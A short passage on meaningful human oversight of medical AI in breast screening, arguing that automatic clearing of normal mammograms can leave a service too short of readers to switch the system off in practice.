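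Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes four conditions for human judgment to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. For automatic clearing, the ability to intervene depends on having enough readers. If a radiologist switches off the AI at the service that clears 300 women a week, readers have to do 600 more reads a week, which would take about six and a half hours at PRAIM's speed for normal examinations. A service that has cut too many staff to cover those hours can't switch the system off in practice.
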